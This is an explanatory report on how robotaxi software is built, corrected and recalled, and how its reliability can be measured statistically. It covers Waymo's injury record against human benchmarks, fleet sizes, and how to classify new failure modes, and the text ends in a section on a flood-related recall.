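# Measuring the Reliability of Self-Driving Software That Is Repeatedly Corrected

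## How learned driving software is built, released and corrected

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving in its approved conditions, without relying on a human to take over immediately. The familiar example is the robotaxi, a driverless car that passengers hail by phone. Several companies in the United States and China now operate thousands of robotaxis. Developers train most of the software on recorded and simulated driving instead of writing it line by line, and they keep changing it, often because a car did something wrong on the road.

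NHTSA, the US regulator of vehicle safety, distinguishes driver assistance from an automated driving system (ADS) by what the human has to do. A "Level 2" assistance system steers and controls speed, but the driver must stay fully engaged. An ADS, which covers Levels 3 to 5, is meant to do the whole driving task within a defined set of conditions. A Level 3 car may still need its driver to take over after a warning. A Level 4 car must bring itself to a safe stop, and driverless robotaxis belong at this level. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab is clearly designed to run without a driver, since it has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the notice that opened an audit of how Tesla certified the car.

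A supervising driver who brakes in time prevents a failure, so failure counts from supervised miles reflect both the software and the human. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that driving without a supervisor exposes situations that humans "might unconsciously smooth over". Waymo has an interest in saying so, because it has a long lead in driverless miles, but the point seems right.

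### Two designs

The older design splits driving into three jobs. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, such as a cyclist forty metres ahead and moving left. Prediction estimates where each object will go next, and planning picks a path around them. Each job can have its own neural network, training data and tests, and engineers can inspect what passes from one job to the next. If the car hits a cone, for example, they can check whether perception had listed it.

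The newer design is a single network that takes in raw sensor data and outputs a path or steering commands. Nobody specifies what its intermediate layers should represent. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies building such systems. Tesla switched from the older design. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that separate modules were much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". The Chinese company WeRide also describes its WRD 3.0 package as a one-stage end-to-end system in its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). The package provides driver assistance and Level 3 driving in cars sold by other manufacturers, and WeRide had delivered more than 100,000 units by the end of September.

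It is harder to name a large operator that still keeps its modules strictly apart. Waymo began that way, with one model to find pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green, and it has since merged them into a few large ones. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its system now has three main parts:

- A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into objects and learned descriptions of the scene. It is the fast part.
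- A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, handles scenes that need more interpretation. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear.
- A "world decoder" takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path.

Engineers can inspect the objects, as in the older design. But during training, error signals run backward through all three parts, so the parts learn together, as they would in a single network. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* concludes from this that both camps exaggerate their differences. In the article, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a system, and that a system with modules can qualify. The article also points out a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's own diagram of its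 supposedly undivided network. This is a fair reading, though it relies on what companies choose to show in their diagrams.

The remaining difference affects how engineers correct failures. If a system produces a list of objects, an engineer can check that list after a failure. With a single network, the engineer has only the sensor data, the path and the many numbers computed in between. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. Axios adds that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo.

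### From data to the whole fleet

A release starts with data. Waymo once relied on recordings of skilled human drivers, but now has far more data from its own driverless cars. It first trains large "teacher" models, which are too big to run in a vehicle, and then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do, a process called distillation. The student drives the car, so an improvement in the teacher benefits passengers only if the student learns to reproduce it.

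Part of the training uses reinforcement learning in simulation, where the model drives in artificial traffic and receives rewards or penalties for the results. Pony.ai, another Chinese robotaxi operator, trains its software in a similar way. Its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with taking the software beyond the limits of human driving data and with solving rare safety problems. Companies write such statements for investors, and the filing describes the method more than it shows that the method works.

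Developers then use simulation again, this time to test the software. The simplest kind replays a recorded drive, in which the other cars can't react to the new software. If it brakes early, the car behind still moves as it did in the recording. In a closed-loop simulation the surrounding traffic responds, so developers can see the effects of a changed decision. Another program, which Waymo calls the Critic, examines driving on the road and in simulation and flags anything unsafe, unlawful or uncomfortable. The company can release the new version if its safety review then finds no unreasonable risk.

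Waymo adapts its driver, its simulator and its Critic from the same underlying model, which is a potential weakness. The Critic is meant to keep the driver from "grading its own homework", in Waymo's phrase, but if the shared model represents a situation badly, the driver could mishandle it and the Critic could still pass the result. Waymo also uses human experts and several other evaluation methods, but it is difficult to judge from its published accounts how independent these are in practice.

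The last step is rollout. A cautious developer puts a new version on a few cars first, perhaps with a test driver aboard, watches for trouble, and widens the release until the whole fleet runs it. If something goes wrong early, most of the cars still have the old version. Neither of Waymo's two accounts gives the number of cars in a first stage or the time between stages. Outsiders can see the service expand in stages, but these may not match the stages of a software release, since one version might run through several expansions and several versions might be released during one. Tesla began commercial Cybercab rides in Austin on September 3, 2026 with a small number of cars, and told NHTSA that it would add vehicles and places gradually. On November 11, its Model Y robotaxis in Dallas began running around the clock with no safety operator in the driver's seat, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半*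 (2026), a report on the Texas fleets by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

### Four ways to correct a failure

A failure event is one occasion on which the system did something unsafe or unlawful. For example, a robotaxi might pull out to pass a garbage truck in a narrow street and force an oncoming cyclist to brake hard. A failure mode is the kind of failure an event belongs to, which here could be pulling out around a stopped vehicle without leaving room for an oncoming bicycle. If another robotaxi does the same behind a delivery van, the two events share one failure mode.

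Exposure is how often the system meets the situation. Counting encounters would be more informative here than counting miles, since a car could drive a thousand miles of freeway without meeting a garbage truck and a bicycle in a narrow street. The operating domain is the roads, places, weather and speeds in which the ADS is approved to drive. If that domain excluded narrow streets, the car should not have been on one.

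The developer has four main ways to respond, and it can combine them.

The company can retrain the model on added examples. Waymo says that its Critic flags poor behaviour, the company generates better alternatives as training data, and the simulator and Critic test the result. Retraining is the only correction that changes the learned model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It doesn't change the sensors or the network's basic structure, and it usually doesn't change how training scores the model's behaviour. A cyclist whom the sensors could not detect before retraining will be just as hard to detect afterwards. The model uses the same weights in every situation, so a change that helps with garbage trucks may cause a regression, a new failure where the earlier version behaved correctly. It is also not obvious what the model has learned from the new examples. It may now leave room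 for bicycles generally, or only when the stopped vehicle looks like a garbage truck.

The second option is to change a rule or a priority outside the main model. The developer might forbid the car to cross the centre line unless a certain distance ahead is clear. In Waymo's cars, such a rule could go in a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and can reject it. The driving model's weights don't change, so it may go on proposing the same bad path, and safety in that street then depends on the check. The check also depends on what the software detects, so a rule about oncoming bicycles does nothing if the software has not detected the bicycle. Waymo describes the layer as itself AI-based, so "rule" is a slightly loose term here. A single network without such a layer has no obvious place for a rule, and the developer would have to alter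 the training instead.

Third, the developer or a regulator can restrict where or when the car may drive. The robotaxi could stay out of narrow streets on collection mornings, for example. This leaves the learned model unchanged but reduces exposure, so failures become rare even though the car handles the situation no better than before. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026, after they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. It was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in the state that year. Although the order applied only to California, Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas by the company's count (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway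 operations of its self-driving cars*). A fall in freeway work-zone incidents after that date would not show that the software had improved, and the restriction does not reduce the cars' exposure to construction zones on city streets.

The fourth response is to give remote staff more to do. In remote assistance, people at a distance answer queries from the vehicle or suggest a path, without driving it. The car might now stop behind any truck in a narrow street and wait for someone to confirm that the way is clear. The driving model can stay the same, and only the rule for when the car requests help has to change. This works well for a car that is stuck, but less well for the car in the example, which pulled out without any sign of uncertainty, unless the developer requires the car to request confirmation. Remote staff are an ordinary part of these services. In foreign markets, for instance,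 WeRide keeps control of the technology and the remote support, while local partners pay for the cars and run the rest of the operation.

### What a software recall is

In the United States, some corrections also become recalls. A recall is a legal procedure in which a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must notify NHTSA and the owners, and fix the defect free of charge. For software, the fix is often an over-the-air update, which doesn't require taking the car to a garage. A robotaxi company that controls its whole fleet may have installed the update on every car before it files the notice.

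The date of a recall can therefore be later than the date of the fix. The recall notice records that the company has acknowledged a defect and what it has done, or will do, about it. It doesn't show that the remedy works, and two of Waymo's defects, involving school buses and closed lanes, came back after the company had declared them fixed. Many corrections never become recalls, such as retraining the software to brake more smoothly or to choose a better place to pull over.

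### How large the fleets are

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. A larger fleet encounters rare situations more often. If each car drives as much as before in similar places, a situation that the 2026 fleet encounters once a month would occur more than once a week.

The other counts are less comparable than they look.

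| Operator | Vehicles | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 4,000 | October 2026 | DiMauro |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 robotaxis | September 30, 2026 | Pony AI |
| WeRide | More than 2,300 robotaxis | October 31, 2026 | WeRide |
| Tesla | 1,507 on the Texas register | Mid-November 2026 | IT之家 |

Pony.ai was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year. WeRide's figure leaves out its driverless buses, street sweepers and other vehicles, which bring its Level 4 fleet to about 4,100.

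Tesla's figure comes from a state register, and a registered car may not have begun carrying passengers. The register had 773 Cybercabs and 734 Model Ys in mid-November. Hale (2026) reported in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that there were 1,107 Cybercabs by the end of the month, of which riders had logged only 518. Some of the others may be in service but not logged, so 518 is closer to a minimum than to a count of the working fleet.

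Baidu's Apollo Go is also among the largest operators, but a current vehicle count is hard to find. Shanghai Metals Market's *Baidu's Apollo Go surpasses 11 million rides* put its fleet at over 1,000 driverless vehicles in May 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 the service covered about 34 million kilometres, or roughly 370,000 kilometres a day, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. A fleet of 1,000 cars would have to average 370 kilometres per car every day, which is a lot for a city taxi, so the fleet has probably grown well beyond the 2025 figure.

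## Reliability as a failure rate: what miles driven can show

A claim that a robotaxi is reliable needs five parts before anyone can check it. The first is a type of failure and its severity, such as a crash that injures someone. The second is a rate, usually failures per million miles. The third is the software version, because the next version may drive differently. The fourth is the operating domain, because a car that does well on wide streets in Phoenix may do badly in snow. The fifth is a confidence level, which limits how often the evidence would support the claim if it were false. A complete claim might be that a particular release has fewer than two injury crashes per million miles on surface streets in Phoenix, at 95% confidence.

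Published robotaxi figures usually don't specify the software version. They combine data from every version the company has run, so readers have to make assumptions to judge the software on the road today.

### How many miles without a failure

Suppose failures happen independently, at a constant rate of R per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a failure is 1 − R. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − R)^n, which is very close to e^(−Rn) when R is small.

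Now suppose a car has driven n miles without a failure, and its developer wants to claim that the true rate is below R. If the true rate were R or worse, a clean run of that length would have a probability of at most e^(−Rn). To make the claim with confidence C, the developer needs this probability to be no more than 1 − C. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

n = −ln(1 − C) / R

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the developer needs about 3/R miles without a failure. At 99%, it needs about 4.6/R. The 95% means that software with a failure rate of R or worse would drive that far without a failure at most one time in twenty, not that the software has a 95% chance of being safe.

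The best-known use of this rule is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They used the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by 0.0000000109, the rate per mile, gives 275 million miles without a death. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far, and concluded that developers could not "simply drive their way to safety". Google's test fleet had 55 cars at the time.

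The death rate has not changed much since. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a rate between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. The 2022 rate of 1.34 would lower the requirement to about 224 million miles. Injuries are far more common, so the same rule requires only 3.9 million miles at the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

The requirement of 3/R miles is a minimum that assumes a clean run, with no deaths. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7/R, or 435 million miles at the 2013 rate. Even a fleet with a true death rate 80% below the human one would have about a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and so of failing the clean-run test.

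Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would have to drive to show that it is safer. It would need 11 billion miles for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A larger improvement would take far fewer miles to detect.

### The miles one version gets

Waymo had driven about 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and reports 271.3 million by the end of June. That is 50.7 million miles in a quarter, or 3.9 million a week. Waymo doesn't report on its safety pages how long one software version stays on the road. A version that ran the entire fleet for a month would accumulate about 17 million miles, or fewer if the rollout were gradual.

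The table shows how long the whole fleet would have to stay on one version at that pace. The last two rows come from applying Kalra and Paddock's comparison formula to Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, as if that rate were known exactly.

| What the developer wants to show | Miles on one version | Fleet time |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, with no deaths | 275 million | 16 months |
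| The same, with one death | 435 million | 26 months |
| Fewer than 77 injuries per 100 million miles, with no injuries | 3.9 million | 1 week |
| Injury crashes have doubled since the last version | About 18 million | 5 weeks |
| Injury crashes have risen by a fifth | About 280 million | 16 months |

The week in the third row is a little misleading, because Waymo's cars would typically be in two or three injury crashes in that time. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in the same areas would be in about 15, so a week or two of driving could still distinguish a typical version from the human average. It is much harder to tell whether a new version is slightly worse than the old one. A release that raised injury crashes by a fifth could be replaced before anyone could detect the increase in the crash counts.

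Larger fleets will shorten the time needed. If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars and each drives as much as now, they would cover the 275 million miles in roughly 14 weeks.

### The injury record

The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers by Waymo's own researchers appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covers 56.7 million driverless miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists its main results: 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, and 82% fewer crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists.

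Waymo has since applied the same methods to almost five times as many miles. Its human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figures to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

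Waymo reports that, through June 2026, its vehicles had 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The published rates and differences imply that Waymo had 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected at the benchmark rate, and three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85% for injury crashes and 85% to 99% for those with a serious injury or death.

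The reduction varies a lot by type of crash:

| Injury crashes through June 2026 | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
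| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear, and a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, suggests that the robotaxi is usually the car in front. The study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), uses the crash reports that operators must file with NHTSA. Many of these reports describe scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, so the researchers read the narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of the 736 crashes on public roads from July 2021 to December 2024. In 64 of those 159, a Waymo car was driving without a human.

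Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (rate ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). Another seven Waymo crashes had an unknown injury severity, but if all seven injured someone, its injury-crash rate would still be about 70% below the human rate. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

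Some breakdowns include too few crashes to be useful. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate, based on two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% below to 269% above. Waymo's newer figures show a clear reduction for cyclists, so the early number was probably noise.

Insurance claims are a third source of evidence, and they reflect who had to pay. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with people driving the newest cars, it had 86% and 90% fewer, respectively. The insurers' association NAMIC still wants credible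 data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before its members price automated miles differently, according to Washington (2026) in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*.

All of these rates are Waymo's, because the other large US operators don't publish the mileage needed to calculate one. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crashes instead of their frequency. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were struck, while for human drivers the two are equally common. Without Waymo, the ratio is 0.14, with a wide interval of 0 to 0.45. The pattern may therefore extend beyond Waymo, but the mix of crashes can't show whether another company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

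It seems well established that Waymo's fleet has had far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average for human driving on surface streets in its main cities, though the exact percentage difference is less certain. Three kinds of data show the lower rate, and one of the analyses is independent, although it relies on Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

### Deaths

There is no comparable finding for deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it reports deaths only within broader outcome categories.

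In the IIHS data, Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is double the national figure that Kalra and Paddock used, partly because a crash between two cars counts twice, once for each driver. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about one fatal crash over the 50 million miles studied. Waymo had none, but human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

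At the same rate, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. A fleet with only two would look much better than average, but the evidence would fall just short of 95% confidence that it was better. This is a rough calculation because Waymo's cities and streets have changed since 2024.

The clean-run rule no longer applies, because Waymo vehicles have already been involved in fatal crashes. Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that a speeding vehicle in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, describes an August 2026 crash, outside the period of Waymo's latest figures, in which a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of an empty Waymo. Nobody blames the robotaxi for either death. But the human benchmark also includes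 drivers who were involved in crashes they didn't cause, so a fair comparison has to count such crashes on both sides.

The result for serious injuries is encouraging because serious injuries and deaths often have the same causes, but it rests on three crashes. Waymo also cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations are useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but they don't test for deaths that only a robotaxi would cause.

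### From the past record to future safety

The argument that Waymo's cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and so next year's cars will too, depends on four premises: the human benchmark is fair, crashes are independent, the roads stay the same, and the software stays the same.

#### Is the benchmark fair?

The choice of benchmark can greatly change the result. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Their area includes Oakland and the surrounding suburbs, where driving is less risky, and they don't add unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark concentrates on the dense streets where its cars work, so it is probably the better match, but it depends more on modelling. Even so, Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 is only about half the lower benchmark. Without the correction for unreported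 crashes, the reduction in Waymo's overall figures would fall from 82% to about 74%.

Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, with nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car. Jang found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of the more serious human ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its airbag crashes are also 82% below the benchmark. This is a strong reply, because empty cars make the injury figures look somewhat better but can't account for the airbag result.

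The comparison also depends on which humans are chosen. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it doesn't make a robotaxi "safe". Waymo defends using the average because that is what its cars would change, and because nobody has mileage data for sober and attentive drivers alone. This seems right if robotaxi rides replace a cross-section of all driving. If they mostly replace trips with sober taxi drivers, the real benefit is smaller, and no public data is good enough to estimate by how much.

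#### Are crashes independent?

The 3/R rule assumes that each mile is independent of the others. That is reasonable for a million human drivers, who make different mistakes, but less so for a fleet of cars that all run the same software. When NHTSA opened an investigation in January 2026 after a Waymo hit a child near a school, it listed about 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of driving system. If that system misreads unlit traffic lights, a power cut could make hundreds of cars fail on the same evening, after years without a problem.

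Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study this problem with a simple model in which x is the chance that the software fails on any one occasion and λ is the chance that a failure is immediately followed by another. If λ equals x, failures are independent and the usual formula holds. If λ is larger than x, failures come in runs separated by long stretches without failure, and the chance of seeing no failure in n occasions rises to about e^(−(1 − λ)xn).

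The required distance therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − λ). If failures came in runs of ten on average, λ would be 0.9, and the 275 million miles would become 2.75 billion. Salako and Zhao's example is a safety system in a nuclear power plant, so applying the model to miles is a loose extension of their work. Their warning that assuming independence can make a reliability assessment "extremely optimistic" applies here too.

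The assumption that crashes are independent matters much less once there are many crashes to count. Waymo's injury rates in its five areas run from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, and independent crashes would produce differences at least that large about 18% of the time, according to a chi-squared test. Even if injury crashes came in groups of four, the interval around the 82% reduction would widen only to about 76% to 87%, so the injury finding would still hold. But past counts can show only the kinds of clustering that have already happened, so they can't rule out a cluster of crashes on one evening during a power cut.

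#### Do the roads stay the same?

Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five areas that see no appreciable snow, but the company keeps expanding. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places Waymo enters later, or to other companies. Waymo responded to this kind of objection in June 2026, saying that its results had held up after it connected its service area around San Francisco Bay and added airports. It also reported a statistically significant reduction in Atlanta, with 86% fewer injury crashes over 5.4 million miles.

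Waymo's results in Atlanta are good evidence that its record carries over to another warm city with ordinary streets. They are much weaker evidence about freeways. Waymo left freeways out of the comparison because it had too few miles on them, and it has since had to take its cars off freeways because of repeated failures in construction zones. A developer also tends to expand first to places where it expects to do well, so later expansions may be harder than past ones.

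#### Does the software stay the same?

This premise is plainly false, and Waymo doesn't claim otherwise. It pools data from different software versions because smaller groups would give weaker statistics, and it notes that researchers do the same with automatic emergency braking from different manufacturers. The comparison is limited because pooled braking data can show whether the technology has helped on average, whereas a passenger's risk depends on the one version driving the car.

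The record is better understood as a test of the company's process for approving software. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark after about 170 million miles, and the figure was still 82% after 271 million. If the benchmark didn't shift much, the injury crash rate over the 100 million miles in between, all driven in the first half of 2026, must have been about the same as before. Teoh and colleagues make a similar point about the longer record. A 2017 study found a crash rate 64% below the human rate, a 2024 study found one 55% below, and theirs found one 68% below.

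We can reasonably infer from Waymo's series of releases that the next one will probably have a good average as well. That inference weakens if the company changes how it trains or approves its software. Statisticians have methods for deciding how much evidence to carry from one version to the next, but these methods require assumptions about what the update changed.

### How a good average can coexist with a dangerous fault

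A fleet's crash rate is the sum, over all situations, of how often each one occurs multiplied by the chance of a crash when it does, so common situations dominate. Intersections account for 389 of the roughly 841 injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided relative to the benchmark. A fleet with a gain that large could be much worse than people in rare situations and still have an excellent overall crash rate.

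In a hypothetical example, a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and meets a stopped school bus with its stop arm out once every 100,000 miles, or 40 times a week. If the software illegally passes the bus one time in four, the fleet would make ten illegal passes a week. If a child steps into the car's path on one in every thousand of those passes, the fleet would hit a child about once every two years.

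This adds 0.0025 injury crashes per million miles to a rate of 0.67, an increase of less than half a percent, which is too small to detect in crash statistics. But if human drivers illegally pass one stopped bus in a thousand, the robotaxi is 250 times as dangerous as they are around stopped buses. The added risk falls on children getting off a bus rather than on everyone who benefits from the robotaxi at intersections.

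Waymo's cars had a fault of this kind. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026. A remote assistant answered "No" to a prompt from a Waymo car, and the car then drove past a school bus whose stop arms were still extended. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, so human drivers broke the law there too. But the local school district had been reporting Waymo cars for the same violation since the start of the school year, and those cars all run one developer's software.

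There was no crash that day, so the incident did not raise Waymo's injury rate. Counting illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus could have revealed the problem without waiting for a child to be hurt.

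## What counts as a new failure mode

People can count a type of failure, such as illegally passing a school bus, only if they know it is a problem. Failures that nobody has thought of go uncounted, and these matter a great deal for software that its developer keeps correcting. A developer that fixes every failure it sees should eventually do well on its own list, but that result gives little idea of how the software will handle something that isn't on the list.

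A failure mode is new if the developer had neither observed it nor tested for it before releasing the software. The same failure mode can therefore be new to one company and known to a competitor, and it stops being new to a company once that company has observed it.

A failure on the road counts as new if nobody had tested for it, even if an engineer had written down the danger. The company can still be at fault if it should have tested for it. Companies rarely publish what they have tested, so outsiders often have to guess whether a failure is new.

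### The sorting problem

Whether a failure counts as a new mode also depends on how finely someone sorts failures. If all crashes count as one mode, no crash after the first is new, but almost every crash is new if modes are defined by details such as the street, the weather and the colour of the other car. A count of new failure modes means little unless the person counting also gives the sorting rule.

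If we sort failures by behaviour, passing a stopped school bus can count as one mode or several. In its investigation of Waymo, NHTSA listed four behaviours: passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload, passing during loading or unloading, passing as the bus finishes, and passing at any time while the stop arm is out. The last overlaps with the others, so one pass can count under two headings.

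Sorting by cause separates school-bus incidents that otherwise look alike. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the school-bus recall filing, Waymo described cars that stopped for a bus, or began to, and then drove on too early. Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, and it had wrongly classified the cars as being in the way. In the Austin incident of January 2026, the car drove on after receiving an answer from a remote assistant. A car that never detected the stop arm would be a third case. A correction for any one of these causes might not fix the other two.

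Waymo had filed a recall over the same behaviour a month before the January incident, so the behaviour clearly wasn't new, but the cause may have been.

Freeway construction zones raise the same problem. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed one behaviour, driving into the zones at speed, to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone. Readers can't tell from this wording how many events each cause explains.

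Failures can be sorted by behaviour or by cause, and a developer can use either method to its advantage. Before a failure, broad categories let the company say that it has dealt with school buses. Afterwards, narrow categories make each event look like a new problem, so no earlier correction appears to have failed. The best protection is probably to settle the categories before release and report the results of both methods. Sorting by behaviour is the better guide to harm, because a child getting off a bus is in the same danger whatever the cause. To judge whether an earlier correction should have prevented the event, it is better to sort by cause.

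### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with vehicles that are dangerous even though no part has broken. A camera in perfect working order may still lose a pedestrian in the glare of a low sun, for example. The standard divides the scenarios that a vehicle may meet into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developer | Area 1 | Area 2 |
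| Unknown to the developer | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers shrink the known hazardous area by improving the design or by keeping the vehicle out of those scenarios. They shrink the unknown hazardous area by searching for problems through analysis, simulation and road driving, because each discovery turns an unknown scenario into a known one.

The four areas are a sensible way to organise the work, but they don't measure how many failure modes remain. The developer needs separate statistical evidence to estimate that, and the standard requires it to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The four areas also leave out exposure, which is how often the fleet meets each scenario. A developer might find 500 hazardous scenarios in a year, each of which its fleet would meet once a century, and miss one that the fleet meets every week.

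It is also hard to say what is "known" to a large company. A remote assistant may have watched cars hesitate in a way that the engineers have never heard about. An update can also make a previously safe scenario hazardous, and the developer's records will still list it as safe until someone runs the test again.

### Where new failures come from

New failures have at least five sources:

- The situation may be rare. Shortly before California barred Waymo from its freeways, one of the company's cars tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which a police car weaves slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, admits to having found the manoeuvre confusing the first time, but slowed down and stayed behind the police.
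- The world may have changed. Rental electric scooters spread through US cities in 2018, and driving data from a few years earlier would have contained almost none.
- Familiar things may occur in an unusual combination. A car may handle police officers well and large trucks well, but not an officer who disappears behind a truck.
- An update may have caused a regression. The software covered by the school-bus recall began with a release of August 20, 2025, which suggests that this release introduced the fault. The timing isn't conclusive, because schools reopen in August and the cars' exposure to school buses would have risen anyway.
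- Human support may have broken down. The remote assistant may give a wrong answer, or a late one, or the car may be unable to reach anyone.

More driving finds rare situations well, but it works less well for the other sources. Miles driven before the scooters arrived contain no evidence about scooters, and driving an earlier version can't reveal a regression in the next one. There are also too many combinations of conditions to wait for them all to occur. With 100 separate conditions, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. Most of these are harmless or absurd, but testing the 100 conditions separately can't show which ones matter.

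Any of the five sources can also produce a fleet-wide failure, in which one condition makes many cars fail at once. This can happen because the cars share software, remote staff and often a phone network. The harm can grow faster than the number of cars, since one stalled car is a nuisance but a hundred may block every route to a fire. A fleet can therefore fail in a new way even when each car does something its developer has seen many times.

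### Floodwater on a fast road

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The road was in San Antonio, Texas, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Because They Might Enter Freeway Construction*. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but drove on. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four days later.

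Waymo had evidently considered floods before the recall. Its software could already identify "potentially untraversable" water. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported the defect only for "higher speed roadways", which suggests that its cars respond differently on slower streets. Waymo also called its new operating limits "additional", so it probably had some already.

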